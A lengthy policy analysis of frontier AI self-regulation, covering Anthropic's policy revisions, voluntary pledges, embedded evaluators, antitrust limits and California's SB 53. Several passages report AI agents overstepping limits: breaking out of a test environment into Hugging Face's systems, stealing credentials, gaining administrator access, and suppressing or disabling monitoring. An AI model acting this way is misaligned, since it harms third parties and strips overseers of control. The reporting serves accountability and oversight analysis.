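At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, whose agreement isn't required. The chief executive, the officer and the board are three veto players in Tsebelis's terms. All are inside the company, and one employs another. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the changes.

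The Trust's powers over Risk Reports come from the same policy, so the board could also remove them after consulting the Trust, including the requirement that the Trust approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. The Trust's power to elect directors is more secure because it comes from special shares, which thezvi describes as carrying no economic rights and no vote on most issues. If the board weakened the policy, the Trust could choose different directors at the next opportunity, unless the founders and employees overruled it. By then the weaker policy might already have governed several releases. Thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

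Anthropic has amended the policy often. Version 3.4 was the ninth version in less than three years. Some amendments made the policy stricter, such as the one in April 2026 that allowed the Trust to request external reviews and veto the choice of reviewers. Others relaxed it. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

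A company can miss a safety commitment and then loosen it, as Anthropic did in 2024. It had promised to run full evaluations every three months and finished one round three days late. It disclosed the delay, along with several other lapses that it considered to pose minimal risk, and then extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing. That may well be true, and a good regulator might have made the same change, but Anthropic didn't need anyone else's approval to make it.

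### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of current capabilities. It turned its most demanding planned security standard, meant to prevent states from stealing a model, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

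Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused to build safeguards while its rivals continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The paused developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Another reason for the rewrite was that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Feasibility was also a concern. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, believes the very highest security standards aren't currently achievable.

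How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under a footnote in the second version, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers overlooked the footnote and thought the pledge was unconditional. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them, and that some people trust its other commitments less as a result.

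Critics have a stronger argument than inconsistency, which is that stopping work on a profitable model because it couldn't be made safe would be a costly and therefore believable warning. That might push governments to solve the problem of competition for everyone. Anthropic would have much less effect if it called the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and released the model anyway. Williams and Freund add that other companies may cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like Anthropic's new reports. They also argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation, as Amodei has since done.

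Williams and Freund's initial reaction to the change was "rather negative", but on balance they came to support it. They think Anthropic could realistically have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because it is honest, and because Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and began to publish its reasoning, including about models it uses only internally.

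An honest weak commitment is probably better than a strong one that the company expects to break. A company that judges its own models will also be reluctant to declare that one has crossed a threshold whenever doing so would hurt the company. This is a less convincing reason to remove the consequences of a crossing, because an outside judge would solve the problem and leave the consequences intact. Anthropic accepts much of this, since it writes in its own safety policy that third parties should ideally determine which safety arguments are adequate.

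The old pledge had already failed the enforcement and reversal tests, so the rewrite mainly reduced *R*, the loss of reputation from going ahead without adequate safeguards. The four later versions have not restored *R*. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but every company has that freedom.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on 6 October with an automated system. A developer can therefore meet a specific goal without outside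 enforcement, although in this case Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

### How twelve frameworks compare

Anthropic's framework is still the most developed of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues compared. They scored each framework against 65 criteria for how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. With the score for each criterion, they published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that others could check their judgements.

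These percentages are measured against a demanding ideal based on industries with decades of experience, so low scores were to be expected. A company that matched the highest score achieved on each criterion would get 54% overall, three times the median. That figure is a better indication of what is feasible today.

The gap between the combined best score (75%) and the median (20%) is widest in governance. Only Anthropic describes an executive in charge of risk in any detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mention a similar role, while the other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero on this criterion. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many of the documents leave it unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it, so outsiders cannot apply the independence test.

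Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes made their commitments weaker or vaguer in revisions without clearly justifying the change. They point out that without a change log, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic keeps such a log, which made the change on insiders easy to find, but a log only records decisions the company has already made.

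Besides relying on documents, the study uses subjective judgements to score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could gain points by clearly describing a mediocre safeguard. Anthropic's 34% also predates the version 3.0 rewrite, which might have raised its score on transparency and lowered it on committing to safeguards in advance. The published total doesn't show which effect would be larger.

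### What the companies stopped in 2026

The best evidence for self-regulation is that, in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work they would have preferred to continue.

OpenAI acted first. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattack and restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The longer pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came later that month.

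*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause. It had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. In its post of 31 August, the company said it had paused higher-risk training environments, which are the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

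In November Anthropic went further, this time without an incident to prompt it. Amodei said the company had postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, because it had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that it has paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing new models in the months before the pause.

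| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training that prepares its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the former; until 28 August for the latter | Both resumed |
| OpenAI, September | Wide access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities | From launch, with no announced end | OpenAI has released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |
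| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until October | Resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Scrapped in favour of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, August | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Temporary pause over |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | On hold until January |
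| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No announced end | Still paused |

Both companies made real sacrifices without an order from a court or a regulator, which is evidence against the claim that commercial pressure always wins. Six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals are a few months behind it, and Amodei calls the delays costly. OpenAI gave up a finished model.

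It is less clear that the frameworks caused these decisions. The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra fit the intended pattern, in which a model reaches a written threshold and the company adds safeguards. Most of the other decisions followed incidents or poor test results that executives judged serious enough to act on. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattack that could have triggered its August pause, and the company made its longest delay after it had dropped its pledge to pause. The evidence that companies restrict or delay their work is therefore stronger than the evidence that their frameworks make them do it. The frameworks may plausibly have helped by creating the tests, the responsible officials and the habit of reporting that allowed executives to notice problems in the first place, but outsiders can't separate that effect from the executives' own caution.

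Neither company needed an outsider's agreement before resuming anything. At OpenAI, the board could have overruled the chief executive. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust could have objected, but the policy gives them a formal say over a restart only where the case for it depends heavily on what rivals are doing. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic set the standard its next model has to meet and will decide whether the model meets it.

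## Pledges to governments and between companies

A developer's safety framework makes commitments to no one in particular. Since 2023 the leading developers have also made joint pledges to governments, which can ask whether the companies kept them. The signatories share one public text, so outsiders can compare the companies, and no signatory can quietly edit it. Breaking such a pledge probably damages a company's reputation more than rewriting its own policy would.

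The effect on *B*, the gain from breaking the rule, is mixed. A company loses less by keeping a pledge when its rivals keep it too, but it also gains more if it breaks the pledge while they hold back. Wildeford calls this a prisoner's dilemma in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* and thinks solving one typically takes regulation. A voluntary pledge carries no fine and gives nobody the power to stop a release, so *F* and *L* are both zero. Google, for example, announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then withdrew that promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

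### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models, with outside help, for dangers such as cyberattack and biological weapons. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. The remaining commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, watermarks on AI-generated audio and images, public reporting, and research. The law firm Slaughter and May noted at the time that the companies already tested their models, and that the text didn't specify what the testing would involve or who would do it.

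The July version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so it didn't cover a new model that only matched its rivals. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they were following them.

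When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, the companies' voluntary commitments stayed in place, because a president has no power to cancel a company's promises. In that narrow sense, the commitments were harder to reverse than a rule with legal force. Leaving them in place put little burden on the companies, since no official was responsible for enforcing them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how well the companies had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of them separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled any disagreements. A company got a point only if this material contained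 evidence that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed that September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were closer to the commitments. If so, the pledge may have changed little. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, which it already had a commercial reason to do.

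The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The best result, 92% for watermarks, is inflated because companies that made no audio or images got those points automatically.

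The scores measure what outsiders could verify, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. The text also does badly on the specificity test. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, largely because the wording was vague.

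Stelling and colleagues later compared twelve safety frameworks, but they graded what companies had written about their plans, so the comparison can't show whether the signatories have kept their 2023 promises any better since.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. The signatories included Chinese, Emirati and South Korean developers as well as American and European ones. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds above which it would consider severe risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

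The deadline seems to have prompted many of the companies to publish. Wildeford, writing from Paris during the summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and an update from Google DeepMind. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the White House scores, because so many companies published the same kind of document at the same time.

Others missed the deadline. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks in 2026, including Anthropic, so by their count at least four signatories had still not published one. The governments behind the summit had no penalty to impose, and they could not object when Anthropic dropped its own pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, although the Seoul text contains a similar promise. In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic asked governments to enforce the transparency of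 companies' safety plans.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of controls. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and to make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator are each to check that these controls work. An independent board committee at each company is to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

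The accord passes the reach test more clearly than the 2023 commitments did, since it covers a model's behaviour while the company is still training it. It does much worse on specificity. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the signatories didn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. An evaluator could therefore help design a company's controls and then approve them. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* supports her point, since it specifies only "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

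*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and according to Crowell & Moring, Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing". The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. On 4 October Trump also announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, with a report due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The task force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who could investigate a developer, but the accord gives these leaders no new power over developers.

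### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord required. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would match Amodei's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Both companies now have agreements with evaluators, but the terms are quite different.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had moved into its offices (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. It withholds architecture details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, and METR also works with OpenAI.

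OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for each of them.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own assessments; Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
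| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests | Findings, except about models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | General lessons; its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

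OpenAI's version falls well short of what Altman promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

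The engagements are also short: four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce's first assessment. Thezvi welcomes them as useful work by credible organisations that OpenAI let in voluntarily, but notes that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied to the critics that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

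The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI announced cover access and publication, but do not appear to give any evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish.

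Publication still matters, because embedded evaluators make breaches more likely to come to light. METR's position at Anthropic is the stronger one because it can publish an unfavourable report over the company's objections and complain publicly about any cuts it considers unjustified (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). But Anthropic invited METR, and no law obliges the company to let it stay.

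### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

A company can admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Slowing down alone is much harder, so Amodei's September essay also called for the companies to coordinate their pace. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of paying users. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They trace the alleged coordination to July. That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build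 the means to slow AI if necessary (Fortune, 2026).

The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can still slow down on its own, even if it is following a rival's public example. The plaintiffs accept this, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They object to rivals deciding the pace together, because customers then can't turn to a competitor that offers something better.

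Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck the ban down and held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement between AI companies to slow development because racing is dangerous would rest on a similar argument and might fail for the same reason.

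The subscribers may still lose, because they have to prove there was an agreement. Several executives endorsing an essay on the same day is weak evidence of one. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused different work at different times, which looks more like separate decisions than a joint plan.

Even so, antitrust risk undermines the most obvious way to make a joint slowdown binding, which is a contract requiring any company that resumes early to pay the others a large sum, like the bet Schelling's house buyer makes. If the slowdown itself broke antitrust law, a court would not enforce the contract, and the companies could owe their customers triple damages for keeping to it.

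One way around the problem is to ask the government to impose the same limit on everyone. US courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to it either. Amodei has suggested a smaller step, in which the government would issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". US lawyers already have several instruments for something like this:

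- Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable reply, known as a business review letter, doesn't stop customers from suing.
- Under the Defense Production Act, companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved by the government have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. It would have to justify an AI agreement on national defence grounds.
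- Congress can pass an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats.

The White House accord does not waive antitrust law for its signatories. They agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may themselves raise antitrust concerns. Agreeing on how to test a model probably carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on when to release it, since companies that share tests can still compete on speed. A waiver that covered release dates would allow the companies to slow down together, but any of them could still refuse.

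## US state laws and agreements that hold companies to their safety frameworks

Unlike voluntary pledges, state laws bind companies whether or not they agree to them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with stronger requirements. California and Delaware have also reached agreements with OpenAI that preserve a committee with the power to halt its releases.

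### What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves to the developer

The central duty in California's SB 53 is for a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The framework must address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so it chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

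| Subject | What the law fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | It must be public and address ten subjects | The thresholds, the safeguards and who applies them |
| Changes | The developer must publish a material change, with its reasons, within 30 days | What to change and when |
| Release | A report summarising the risk assessments must appear by the day of release | Whether to release the model |
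| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | How to use the model, and whether to propose a different schedule |
| Incidents | Critical safety incidents must reach the same office within 15 days | Whether, in the first instance, an event meets the definition |
| Public statements | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal | What to leave out to protect trade secrets or security, if it explains why |

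A developer doesn't need anyone's approval to change its framework, and SB 53 sets no standard for the reasons it gives. The law also lets a developer publish a change after it takes effect, whereas Anthropic's own policy promises publication by that day. Read literally, SB 53 would let a developer relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the change a month later. A court might reject this reading, because the developer has to comply with a framework that is public.

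The law covers all three frontier risks, but with high thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Because of the oversight condition, a model's attack on a power grid might not count if criminals directed it closely throughout, regardless of the damage.

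Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. Anthropic now takes in that much within minutes. The penalty provisions don't let anyone block a release or order a developer to improve a weak framework. The law may do more to increase the chance that violations are detected, because it creates a paper trail and protects some whistleblowers.

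Those employees can sue a developer themselves if it retaliates against them. A judge can order the developer to stop, and the order stays in force during an appeal. But the new protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to act. It might not have helped the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired over information shared in an outside collaboration.

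In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators accepted a much narrower version. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard if it is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard still violates SB 53. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and Congress could override it entirely.

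### The first test: GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks, a dispute arose over whether a developer had followed its own framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified at the High level for cyberattack. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking the new law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

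The Midas Project argues that OpenAI failed to comply with its Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It says the framework calls for special safeguards on models with High cyber ability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. It argues that the model had reached that level by OpenAI's own account, but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

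OpenAI disputes the first step. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model.

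The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. It also questioned the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

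OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But its position would be stronger if it had settled the question earlier. SB 53 made this easy, since OpenAI could lawfully have removed the disputed duty by amending the framework, then released the model and published its reasons within 30 days.

Under the law, a developer that makes a misleading claim about its compliance has a defence if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The text in AGORA contains no such defence for failing to follow the framework itself. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't could protect the company from a penalty for saying it had complied. That belief wouldn't protect it from a penalty for releasing the model without them, though it might reduce the amount.

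No court has ruled on the question, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself. Outsiders can't distinguish an investigation that ended in agreement with OpenAI from no investigation at all, so other developers have learned little about how carefully they need to follow their frameworks.

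### Which framework does the law enforce?

The dispute also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company can be fined for leaving out a specific safeguard it committed to. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks gives a company almost nothing to violate.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes it as a narrower and weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The campaign says it leaves out the earlier commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a Critical level. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluations, but the new document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new document also applies largely to released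 models, while the Preparedness Framework covers models used inside the company too.

Calvin co-wrote the review, so it isn't independent of the earlier criticism. But these differences matter if the attorney general can enforce only the newer document, because OpenAI could then make stricter promises to the public than those a court could hold it to.

One possible reply is that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. Another is that the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer claims about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework, knowing that it didn't, the attorney general could sue over the claim even if he couldn't enforce the framework. No judge has heard either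 argument.

### Why the Hugging Face breach reportedly fell outside the law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. The incident triggered neither the disclosure rules nor the enforcement rules of SB 53, according to a Politico report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Many people had assumed that a frontier safety law would cover this kind of event. OpenAI made the incident public itself.

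The explanation is mostly in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

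The agents stole credentials and copied private code, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests damage approaching $1 billion. That rules out the first three. The fourth is harder to rule out because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their willingness to deceive the company, so the exception for tests may not apply. But agents that exchange messages through an unapproved channel haven't necessarily deceived anyone.

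A later discovery looks closer to the fourth situation. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the attorney general's account in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public can't check whether OpenAI also filed an incident report with the state, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027.

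A developer can still be liable for an event that isn't reportable. If OpenAI's framework had promised to contain and monitor models during testing, failing to do so could have been a violation even if no agent had reached Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain notes OpenAI's admission that its monitors of the agents' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Whether the law covered the breach therefore depended partly on what OpenAI had written in May. It is also unclear whether a framework that mostly concerns released models satisfies SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use.

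California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI over the breach in November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That is a small fraction of SB 53's maximum, but the state can also ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, a remedy that SB 53's penalty section does not provide.

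### The amendments OpenAI backed

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It had fought an earlier bill that would have required safety tests before some releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and OpenAI didn't support SB 53 until he had signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models couldn't get around internal controls.

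This would close a gap, since the monitors that should have watched the agents' reasoning weren't running. Calvin, who is often critical of OpenAI, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. But OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own internal systems. An attack like that might not count on its own, although it could be a clearer warning of loss of control than a minor intrusion into a third party's systems.

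OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. The changes would not have given the state the power to stop training. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has said that a national law should include a way to pause development.

### What New York and Illinois add, and who checks the checkers

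New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

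The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban on release and brought the law closer to California's. Under the ban, a court could have decided that a model was too dangerous to release even though the developer's own framework allowed it. The state now mainly checks whether the developer has kept its commitments and reported honestly.

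Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An audit raises *p*, the chance that someone detects a violation, in the earlier condition for keeping a costly rule. California's attorney general must rely largely on what developers publish, what whistleblowers tell him and what he can obtain by subpoena. A good auditor would look at the test records every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Such an audit would have been useful in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where outsiders had to infer from published documents which safeguards OpenAI had used.

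A developer can still pass an audit by following a weak framework, and an auditor whom the developer can replace is only partly independent. Two California bills address who carries out audits. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors, from 2027, to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits under state law, and would have given the public a way to report their misconduct. It would not itself have required any developer to be audited.

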